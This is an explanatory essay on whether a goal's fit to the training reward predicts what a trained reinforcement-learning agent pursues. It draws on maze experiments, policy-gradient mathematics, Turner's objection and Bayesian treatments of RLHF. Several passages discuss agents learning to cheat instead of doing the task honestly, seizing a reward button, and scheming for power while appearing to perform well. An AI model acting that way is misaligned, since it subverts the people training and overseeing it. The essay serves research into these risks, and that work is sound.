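# Fit to the training objective as a reason to expect a goal in a trained agent

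## What does it mean for a goal to fit the training objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and some actions bring a reward, a number that the designer has assigned to good results. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions based on its observations. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training means running the agent through many episodes and changing the parameters a little each time, so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. This process increases the training objective, which is the reward the agent can expect, averaged over the situations it trains in.

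Training shapes an agent's behaviour but doesn't directly specify its goal, and quite different goals can call for the same behaviour in the situations that training contains. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them for something other than what the designers had rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI safety), makes the general point that agents that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on their motivations. Predicting what a trained agent will do in new situations therefore requires guessing its goal, and a natural rule is to favour the goals that would have earned more reward in training.

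That guess can be stated in Bayesian terms. A goal hypothesis is a candidate description of what the agent pursues. Its prior is the probability an observer gives it from knowledge of the training process, before looking at how the trained agent behaves. Its likelihood is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as the observer then sees this one behave. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the observer's probability after seeing the behavior. Suppose the observer initially considers one hypothesis three times as probable as its rival, then sees the agent do something nine times as probable under the rival. The rival is now three times as probable as the first hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues write the posterior over an agent's objectives in this form. They mention a popular choice of likelihood,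 in which an agent with reward function R takes a course of action τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that better courses are much more probable but the agent can still make mistakes.

The outcome of training depends on more than reward. Every learning process has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over another apart from the training data and the reward, such as the network's architecture or a leaning towards simple solutions. As Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization*, when two settings of the parameters both score well in training, inductive bias and chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, determine which one training produces.

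### The mouse and the cheese

An example from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates fit. A mouse moves about a maze and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese, which lies in the top-left corner in most training mazes. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that the designer did not want but that leads to similar behaviour in training. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse goes to the same place under both goals. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing situations, where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one.

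The fit of a goal is the expected training reward of an agent that competently pursues it in the training situations. Let α be the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and suppose that in those mazes the corner-seeker goes to the corner, stays there and earns nothing. Then:

fit of "go to the cheese" = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 1 = 1

fit of "go to the corner" = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0 = 1 − α

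Regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward the agent achieves. For the corner-seeker, it equals α, the fraction of mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. If α is 2%, the corner-seeker earns 0.98 on average and the cheese-seeker earns 1.00. If the cheese is always in the corner, α is 0 and both earn 1.00, so measuring training reward cannot distinguish them. Goals that tie like this are called training-equivalent.

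Mazes in actual experiments are less simple. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses an open grid of 11 by 11 cells and gives a reward of γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese at step T, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, even a perfect mouse usually scores less than 1, which is a good reason to use regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score. The paper's α is the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed on a random cell. One cell in 121 is the corner itself, so the cheese is away from the corner in slightly fewer than α of the mazes. The corner-seeker may still reach the cheese on its way to the corner. If it does so in a fraction h of the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, its regret drops, ignoring discounting, from about α to about α(1 − h).

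A mouse that wants only to reach the corner has no preference about what it does next, so it could sit still or go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore count a maze as distinguishing if at least one of the best ways of pursuing the proxy goal does badly by the intended goal, even if another does well.

These details barely change the figure of 0.98. It matters more that regret is the share of distinguishing situations multiplied by the average loss in those situations. An agent that seeks the corner and loses all the reward in 2% of mazes has the same fit as one that dawdles and loses a tenth of the reward in 20% of mazes, though the two would behave very differently in a new maze.

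### What the number depends on

The reward an agent earns depends on its skill as well as its goal. Suppose a cheese-seeker gets lost in 5% of mazes, wherever the cheese is, and a corner-seeker never gets lost. With α at 0.02, the cheese-seeker earns 0.95 and the corner-seeker 0.98, even though the cheese-seeker would earn more if it never got lost either. The word "competently" in the definition of fit keeps such differences in skill out of the comparison, but it also makes the comparison an idealized one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction when it rates an agent's goal-directedness by comparing its performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. An agent that builds a mediocre tower because it is bad at measuring blocks can still count as fully goal-directed if it did its best.

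Two goals may fit the training objective equally well until the agent becomes competent. In an environment that Shah and colleagues call Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent chopped badly, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both called for getting better at chopping. Once it chopped well, the two goals called for different behavior. The agent cut down all the trees in most of its environments, earned almost no reward for a long time, and only then learned to leave the last few trees standing.

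How well a goal fits depends on the agent's beliefs as much as its skill. A mouse that wants cheese but assumes it is always in the corner will run to the corner every time and earn 0.98, just as a corner-seeker does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the essay that the Alignment Forum piece above clarifies, treats training as a process that selects among motivations by their effects. Its example is an agent that wants a high reward number in the log files. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, pursuing this goal does nothing to strengthen it. If the agent's best option is to do the rewarded task, which raises both numbers, training will strengthen the goal. The essay adds that goals far downstream of reward, meaning those that reward is only a step towards, seem to depend more heavily on good decision-making. Unlike a mouse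 that likes cheese for its own sake, a mouse that collects cheese because it expects a good record to get it out of the maze needs a correct theory of its training.

A goal's fit also depends on the set of situations considered. "Go to the corner" has a fit of 1 when α is 0, 0.98 when α is 0.02 and 0 when α is 1. Shah and colleagues give a case where lengthening the episodes is enough to change a goal's fit. Their agents were rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so in episodes of that length an agent would do well whether it always preferred shields to apples or preferred them only under threat. An agent trained on these short episodes and tested over 200 steps kept gathering shields, at the expense of apples, after most of the monsters were gone. At that stage, agents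 trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as a random agent would.

The intended goal may not be the one that fits best. It fits best in the maze example because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare mazes that distinguish the goals. They acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in such cases. Suppose a faulty sensor gives reward at the corner in every maze, wherever the cheese is, and nowhere else. With α at 0.02, the corner-seeker now earns 1.00 and the cheese-seeker 0.98. High fit may therefore be a reason to expect a goal even when it isn't the one people intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of fault goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective fails to capture what people want. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that only looked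 right during training, even though the objective may be perfectly correct. Both can happen at once. Flawed rewards are a practical worry for language models, which can gain reward by satisfying a mistaken test.

### What "having a goal" means

Claims about what a network wants should be read modestly. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing a certain task well, even if the network has no inner representation of the goal and no desire for it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this by measuring how accurately one can predict a policy from the assumption that it pursues a given utility function (a score for outcomes), while assuming as little as possible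 about everything else. On such a measure, a mouse that wanders at random scores zero for cheese-seeking, and a mouse that always takes the only best route scores high.

A useful goal hypothesis has to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out in a footnote that any behaviour is optimal for the goal of doing exactly that, but such a goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse looking for cheese might want a particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and in a maze with no cheese, every path is an equally good pursuit of cheese. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits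 the system. One can accept most of this and still use goals to predict behaviour. The difference between wanting "this cheese" and wanting "any cheese" matters for prediction only if the two goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation of interest.

The doubt that a trained network has one unified goal is harder to dismiss. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes parted, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The gain is moderate, but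 it suggests that the network has several goals that different surroundings bring out, rather than one goal plus noise.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader doubt about language models. It splits the models' errors into a consistent part, the kind that steadily pursuing a wrong goal would produce, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. The varying part made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This counts against explaining the failures of these 2025 models by a single wrong goal. It has less bearing on whether goals can describe what a model does successfully.

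We can still measure how well a mixed policy fits the training objective. "Go to the cheese when it is close, otherwise to the corner" is a goal hypothesis like any other, and if the cheese is close in half of the distinguishing mazes, its regret at α = 0.02 is 0.01. But if we allow hypotheses like this, we have little reason to expect the true description of an agent to be short.

Suppose someone knows how the mouse was trained but has not yet watched it in a new maze. Should a score of 1.00 against 0.98 make "go to the cheese" the more probable goal, and by how much? One could answer hardly at all, because the scores are almost equal, or overwhelmingly, because over a million episodes a corner-seeker would have missed the cheese about twenty thousand times. If the cheese had never left the corner, both goals would have scored the same, and any reason to favour one would have to come from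 something other than reward.

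## Why would higher training reward make a goal more likely?

People who expect the mouse to want cheese rather than the corner usually rely on a selection argument. Training strengthens whatever was happening inside the agent when it earned reward. If wanting cheese led the mouse to actions that earned reward, training strengthened that want, so wants of this kind should be common in the trained agent.

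*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the argument in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the agent that affect its actions. One example is a circuit in a cleaning robot's network that makes a grabbing movement more likely when trash is near. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the agent's action probabilities, which could be estimated by disabling the circuit and measuring how much they change. When grabbing trash earns reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make grabbing more likely in that situation, which strengthens the circuits that already made it more likely. A motivation, in the essay's sense, is a pattern that makes the agent more likely to take whatever actions it believes will bring about some result. In the maze, a pattern aimed at cheese makes the mouse more likely to take actions that reach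 the cheese, and reaching it earns reward. The reward increases the pattern's influence, so the pattern helps to cause its own growth, whether or not the mouse knows it is being trained.

The two factors in this model are reward and inductive bias in a broad sense, which includes the tendencies a language model picks up from imitating human text before reinforcement learning begins. The essay compares combining them to Bayesian updating. It argues that we should expect something like a draw from the posterior, not necessarily the option that reward favoured most, because nobody optimizes an agent's behaviour without limit. An observer should include both factors in a goal's prior weight.

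In a follow-up, the model's author called it quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term, but listed some important omissions. The model leaves out reflection, in which an agent thinks about its own motivations and perhaps revises them, and which the author says might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also leaves out cultural change. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and AI systems that communicate and keep memories could change each other's motivations after training. Finally, the model omits various concrete ways training might produce a motivation. The argument should therefore work better for an agent fresh from training than for one that has had a long time to reconsider its motivations.

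### Two goals competing for a share

A very simple agent shows how the mechanism works. At the start of each episode it follows one of two fixed sub-policies, say "go to the cheese" with probability p1 and "go to the corner" with probability p2. Each sub-policy has a score, z1 or z2, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p1 = exp(z1) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2))

The log-odds, ln(p1/p2), are then z1 − z2. Training can change the scores but not the sub-policies. If the sub-policies earn R1 and R2 on average, the agent's expected reward is J = p1R1 + p2R2. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse this set-up for any number of sub-policies in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

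Under the plain gradient, each score changes at a rate equal to the slope of J with respect to that score:

dz1/dt = p1(R1 − J) = p1p2(R1 − R2)

dz2/dt = p2(R2 − J) = −p1p2(R1 − R2)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the growth of the log-odds:

d ln(p1/p2)/dt = 2p1p2(R1 − R2)

The better sub-policy gains, but very slowly while its share is small, because p1 multiplies everything.

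The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour instead of how far it moves the scores. When p1 is close to 0, a change in the log-odds hardly affects what the agent does, so the method allows a larger change. Formally, it divides the slope of J by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameter. With the log-odds as the parameter, the slope is p1p2(R1 − R2) and the Fisher information is p1p2, which leaves:

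d ln(p1/p2)/dt = R1 − R2

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes how a type with above-average success spreads through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this rule with softmax policy gradient, and explains that softmax policy gradient is slow to revive a rare option because its update has an extra factor of the option's own probability.

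Suppose the better sub-policy earns 1.0, the other earns 0.9, and the better one starts with a share of 1 in 1,000. Its log-odds start at ln(1/999), or about −6.9, and must rise to 0 to reach even odds. At a steady rate of 0.1, this takes about 69 units of time, where one unit is the number of updates whose step sizes add up to 1. Under the plain gradient, the initial rate is about 0.0002. Integrating from starting odds of 1 to k gives a time of (k − 1/k + 2 ln k) / (2(R1 − R2)), which is about 5,060 units for k = 999.

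| Starting share of the better goal | Reward difference | Time to even odds, natural gradient | Time to even odds, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 46 | 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 69 | 5,060 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 230 | 2,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 345 | 25,300 |

The last two rows use the reward difference from the maze where the cheese is away from the corner 2% of the time. Making the better goal ten times rarer adds a fixed delay under the natural gradient but multiplies the time by almost ten under the plain gradient.

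Given enough time, the better sub-policy takes over under either rule. Barzdukas and colleagues prove for the plain gradient that the share of every sub-policy with less than the maximum reward shrinks towards zero. Before that, the starting shares can matter more than the rewards. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and a worse one at 1%, the agent came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When those two shares were swapped, the agent first moved towards the worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

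Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on transcripts from two invented characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt has label A and refuses when it has label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on label-A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning can evidently select among patterns a neural network already has. But the researchers had deliberately trained these patterns into the model, and they don't expect their setup to closely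 resemble natural cases.

Treating a real network as a mixture of fixed goals is a simplification. Any goals a real network has share parameters, so strengthening one can alter another. They also change during training, and several can push towards the same action at once. For example, the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went for the cheese in some surroundings and the corner in others, and it would be hard to describe as two sub-policies, each with its own share. The derivation shows why a difference in reward and a goal's starting strength should both matter, but the times it gives are not forecasts for any actual training run.

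### Reward received and reward that would have been earned

In the derivation, R1 affects the scores because the agent sometimes follows sub-policy 1 and collects the reward. The smooth equations make this easy to forget, since they use exact averages, while real training works from a limited number of trials. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) sets out the update after a single trial. Let c be the action the agent took, P the probability of an action, η the learning rate, and A the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. Then:

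change in the score of c = η(1 − P_c)A

change in the score of any other action j = −ηP_jA

The change in action j's score does not depend on the reward j would have earned. The score can rise when the chosen action does badly, because A is then negative, but it rises by the same amount whether j would have done well or badly.

Fit, by contrast, is the reward that a competent pursuer of the goal would have earned. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a mouse runs to the corner in every maze. In 2% of mazes it finds nothing there, and nothing in its experience shows that going to the cheese would have earned a reward. "Go to the cheese" has a fit of 1.00, yet it gains no credit until the mouse wanders onto some cheese. If a goal guides the agent in one episode in a million and training lasts 10,000 episodes, the agent has about a 1% chance of ever acting on it.

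This limit also applies to the natural gradient. If the agent tries an option once in a thousand episodes, a version that learns from samples has to make that one update about a thousand times larger to keep the average rate at R1 − R2. An option that the agent never tries produces no update to enlarge. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the correction for rarity remains in the replicator-style rule, where it makes the updates noisier, but cancels out in softmax policy gradient.

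Luck in the early trials can therefore affect which goal training strengthens. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the AI safety group Geodesic simulated an agent that can do a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1.0. When the updates use exact averages, an agent that rarely cheats at the start learns the honest method first and moves to cheating only with further training. When the updates use small samples, some runs from the same starting point happen to cheat in the first few steps and learn to cheat instead. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current language models never learned certain forms of cheating that training would have rewarded, because they never tried them. It also describes a model that gets caught at a crude cheat early, learns to avoid it, and so never discovers a subtler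 version that would have been rewarded.

### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives the main statement of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues against the belief that reinforcement learning will by default produce agents that primarily want reward, meaning agents that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his view, reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network. When someone enjoys going out for pizza with friends, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby and the company will be fun. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash away, this strengthens the robot's trash-related computations. Seizing the button might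 earn the robot far more reward, but it has never acted on a wish for the button, so training has no such wish to strengthen.

Turner argues that the proofs that certain reinforcement learning algorithms find the best possible policy rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world. Value iteration, one of these algorithms, calculates the value of each situation by passing rewards back from the situations that can follow it. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would eventually send the agent to get it. A real agent won't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

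Turner also argues directly against the selection argument. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most humans don't aim to do that, so being selected for X does not imply wanting X. This is a good argument against inferring that an agent wants reward because it was selected by reward, but a weaker one against using fit as evidence about goals in general. Curiosity and the wish for children plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce, so evolution did produce motives with high fit, even though it didn't produce a direct desire to spread one's genes. Turner himself says that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever reliably accompanies reward. This is a reason to doubt that fit can single out one goal, but not a reason to expect a goal that fits badly.

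In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict the consequences of actions. A commenter in a later forum discussion argued that the conclusion can fail even there, using the example of a two-armed bandit, where an agent chooses between two levers and only one gives a reward. Suppose a simple network without memory learns to choose the left lever, which gives the reward, and then training stops and the levers swap. The network keeps choosing left, because training gave it only a habit of doing so. If training resumes, the change to the right lever may take a long time, because the factor p1p2 is close to zero when one option has almost all the probability.

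A network with memory can behave differently. Suppose it sees its past rewards and trains on a bandit whose rewarded lever sometimes changes. Even with all its parameters frozen, it picks the wrong lever a few times after a change, perhaps five, and then switches. A model-free algorithm has produced an agent that tracks reward. This is consistent with Turner's account of how credit works, since training strengthened reward tracking because it earned more reward. But the account alone can't rule out agents that pursue reward, because whether they emerge depends on what the agent had occasion to do in training.

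### Exploration, planning and generalization

The gap between the reward a goal received and the reward it would have earned shrinks as the agent explores more widely. Over ten million episodes, even a goal that guides the agent in one episode per million will do so about ten times. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue that exploration deserves more attention from researchers because it determines which motivations are ever rewarded or penalized. An agent may try many different actions while acting on only a few motivations.

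An agent that understands its situation can plan an action that serves its goal and succeed at the first attempt, so training can start to reinforce the goal without a long period of blind trial and error. In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that for an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Wei Dai suggested that this could begin when an agent that receives its reward as an input becomes curious about the number and considers trying to raise it. Quintin Pope objected that the training algorithm cannot look ahead, so if the agent never explores in that direction, nothing pushes it there. Oliver Sourbut took a position between these, writing that an untried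 action can gain strength, but only as a side effect of what the network learns from other actions.

An agent's planning can also prevent training from moving it toward a goal that earns more reward. Turner describes an agent that has come to care about putting trash away and foresees that pressing the reward button would change what it cares about. It therefore avoids the button, so training never reinforces pressing it. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is plausible if reward and task completion differ only in rare and dramatic cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if small differences are always present. An agent trained on human ratings, for instance, can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. Finnveden's point seems right for most training that relies on human judgement, since an agent can't easily avoid an opportunity that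 occurs in nearly every episode.

Generalization lets a pattern gain strength in situations where it has never acted. If seeking cheese earns reward in one maze, the resulting update will probably make the mouse more inclined to seek cheese in other mazes. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, builds this into a toy model close to the replicator equation. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to that task, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. With more environments, reward-focused reasoning could take over even when its starting share was smaller. On a log-log plot, the boundary between the cases where it took over and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line.

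That result assumes that reasoning about reward makes the agent more successful on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The essay describes several of the result's other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it. If task-specific skills carry over better than reasoning about reward, adding environments could strengthen those skills instead.

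## How much prior weight is a difference in reward worth?

Training tends to favour goals that earn more reward, but an observer also has to know how strongly it does so to put a probability on a goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes two ways of thinking about what stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects for. SGD is the standard way of training a neural network, and it bases each small change to the parameters on a random batch of experience. In the "contributors to reward" frame, SGD selects only for high reward. Simplicity matters only if it helps the agent earn reward, for instance because a goal that takes up few parameters leaves more of the network free for skills. In the "extra criteria" frame, SGD also selects for simplicity or other properties in their own right. It might then favour an agent with a simpler goal even if that agent earns slightly less reward, much as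 scientists sometimes prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits the data better.

If only reward counts, training favors "go to the cheese", which earns 1.00, over "go to the corner", which earns 0.98, apart from noise and slack in training. If simplicity also counts, the result depends on whether "go to the corner" is simpler by enough to make up for earning 0.02 less reward.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger told Carlsmith that these are two views of the same question, provided one gets the constants right. One reason to agree is that if a process maximizes reward minus c times complexity, its result is both the highest-reward solution at that level of complexity and the simplest at that level of reward. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that this makes the choice of frame irrelevant. He imagined someone who is searching very hard for the cheapest house but also has other preferences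 that we understand poorly. To predict which house they bought, he would look at the price. It is sensible to rely on the known criterion when the others are vague, and this is a good reason to start from fit. But it assumes that the vague preferences are fairly weak, and an observer still needs to find out how strong they are.

Carlsmith also gives a toy case about schemers, agents that earn reward in training as a means to power for some other, long-term goal. Suppose there are 2^100 goals that would make an agent a schemer for every goal that wouldn't, a ratio he stresses is made up. A goal chosen at random would almost certainly produce a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, it provides at least one bit of selection, and 100 steps can overcome the non-scheming goals' disadvantage. A large training run might have more than a million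 steps, according to a friend of Carlsmith's.

The toy case shows that ratios like 2^100 to 1 are less daunting on a log scale, where training can reduce them one bit at a time. But training only reduces the ratio if it distinguishes between the goals being compared. If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward, a step that halves the set of goals by discarding those with low reward doesn't change the ratio of schemers to non-schemers.

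A more careful calculation uses the simple agent that mixes two goals. Under the natural policy gradient, its log-odds grow at the steady rate R1 − R2, so each goal's share after a time t is its starting share times exp(tR), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. A disadvantage of 2^100 to 1 is 69.3 in natural logarithms, and a reward difference of 0.02 removes it in about 3,470 units of time. Under the plain gradient, removing it would take about 3 × 10^31 units. This suggests that one bit per step is optimistic for a learner that must try the better goal by chance before it can reinforce it, although a count of possible goals isn't the same as a goal's share of an agent's episodes.

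The natural-gradient result has a form that turns up repeatedly in this subject:

new odds = starting odds × exp(c × difference in reward)

The constant c is the exchange rate between reward and probability. Its value makes an enormous difference:

| c | Odds multiplied by, for a reward difference of 0.02 | Odds multiplied by, for a reward difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 490 million |
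| 1,000 | 490 million | about 10^87 |

So the difference between scores of 1.00 and 0.98 could matter very little or be decisive. Two lines of theory give a value for c, one based on how much experience the agent has had and the other on a penalty that developers often add when training language models.

### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a form of Bayesian inference about the network's parameters. They give each setting w of the parameters a weight:

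weight of w ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n × regret of w)

Here φ is a prior over parameter settings and n is the number of trajectories (complete episodes) that the learner has taken into account. The exponential comes from a correspondence between control and prediction in which probability is proportional to e^(−cost). Low regret is the same as high fit, so n has the same role as c. The word "prior" can mislead here because it applies both to φ, which describes the network before training, and to the weighted result, which describes what training should produce. An observer who trusted the formula would use that result as the prior weight of a goal before watching the trained agent.

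The regret in this formula is estimated from trajectories that other versions of the agent produced, typically earlier ones in the same run. Each trajectory is weighted by how many times likelier w is to produce it than the version that did. If that version took a certain route once in a thousand episodes and w would always take it, the trajectory counts a thousand times when scoring w. The idealized learner therefore scores a policy by the reward it would have earned, even where the agent behaved differently. This works only if every relevant trajectory has some chance of appearing in the data, and the estimate is very noisy when those trajectories are rare.

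Many parameter settings produce almost the same behaviour, so the probability of a kind of solution is the total weight of a whole region of settings. Elliott and colleagues work with the region's free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of that total, so a lower F means a more probable region. They prove that for large n, under certain conditions:

F ≈ nG + λ ln n

In the term nG, G is the estimated regret of the best setting in the region. For a corner-seeker with a regret of 0.02 per trajectory, nG is 200 after 10,000 trajectories.

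In the term λ ln n, λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. As n grows, the factor exp(−n × regret) suppresses every parameter setting whose regret exceeds the best nearby value by much more than 1/n. The volume of the remaining settings shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n. Suppose regret rises with the square of the distance from the best setting in each of d directions and doesn't change in the others. The remaining volume then shrinks as n^(−d/2), so λ is d/2, and the other directions add nothing to it. A solution is complex in this sense if it requires precise values for many parameters, regardless of how many words it takes to describe the network's goal.

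The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n. One of these is the direct effect of φ, which stays constant as n increases. But Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that this effect can matter a great deal when n is small.

Now compare a simple solution that has some regret with a more complex one that has less. Let δG be the difference in regret and δλ the difference in complexity. The simple solution's disadvantage in regret grows in proportion to n, while its advantage in complexity grows only with ln n, so the more complex solution eventually wins. The two are level at the switching point n*, where:

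n*/ln n* = δλ/δG

Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in their cheese mazes at about 126, on average, for a mouse that heads for the corner and about 329 for one that goes straight to the cheese. The difference is about 203. The following switching points combine that difference with invented differences in regret, so they illustrate the formula and don't describe any real training run:

| Invented difference in regret | Trajectories at the switching point |
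|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43,000 |
| 0.02 | 118,000 |
| 0.01 | 252,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 million |

Cutting the difference in regret to a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.01, multiplies the required experience by nearly six.

The change at the switching point is abrupt. With a difference in regret of 0.05, going 1% past 43,000 trajectories makes the cheese-seeker hundreds of millions of times more probable than the corner-seeker. By this account, close rewards rarely justify moderate odds. One solution should almost always be overwhelmingly more probable, and the main uncertainty is which side of the switching point the training run is on. A preference built into the starting network matters little. If φ favoured the corner-seeker by an extra factor of 2^100, the switching point would move by only about 1,500 trajectories.

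These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. First, the estimates of λ varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 47 for the corner-seeker and 85 for the cheese-seeker. If the difference in complexity were 100 instead of 203, the switching point in the top row would fall to about 20,000. Second, the formula omits terms that could also change the switching point.

The more serious problem is the meaning of n. In one run, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 gradient steps, each using 9,600 mazes in parallel, or roughly 19 million trajectories in total. With a difference in complexity of 203, the formula would still favour the corner at that point only if the difference in regret were below about 0.0002. The true difference must have been far larger, because the cheese was on a random cell in 60% of episodes. Each trajectory evidently moved the network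 much less than it would move an ideal Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues assume only that n is related in some way to the number of trajectories seen. The formula is therefore more useful for its general form, in which the weight on regret grows in proportion to experience and the weight on complexity only in proportion to the logarithm of experience, than for predicting when a particular agent will change its goal.

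### Reward against distance from the starting model

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has learned to imitate human text, they often penalize it for moving too far from that starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. If π is the trained model, π0 the starting model and r(x) the reward for output x, training then aims to maximize:

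J = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π0)

The coefficient β determines how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into J = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first part doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the maximum. The formula has the form of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole trajectories instead of single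 texts.

Here the exchange rate c is 1/β. If β is 0.1 and one answer earns 0.2 more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If β is 0.01, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 490 million. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest reward, however small its lead. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored every output, because the plain objective does not reward variety. So with no penalty and unlimited optimization, Carlsmith's "contributors to reward" frame would be exactly right about outputs.

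The penalty applies to what the mouse does in each maze, so 1/β should not be used to convert a difference in average reward into odds between goals. Suppose a mouse trains with β at 0.1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of mazes. In those mazes, a trajectory that reaches the cheese earns 1 more than one that doesn't, and the formula multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Putting the average rewards of the two goals, 1.00 and 0.98, into the formula would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

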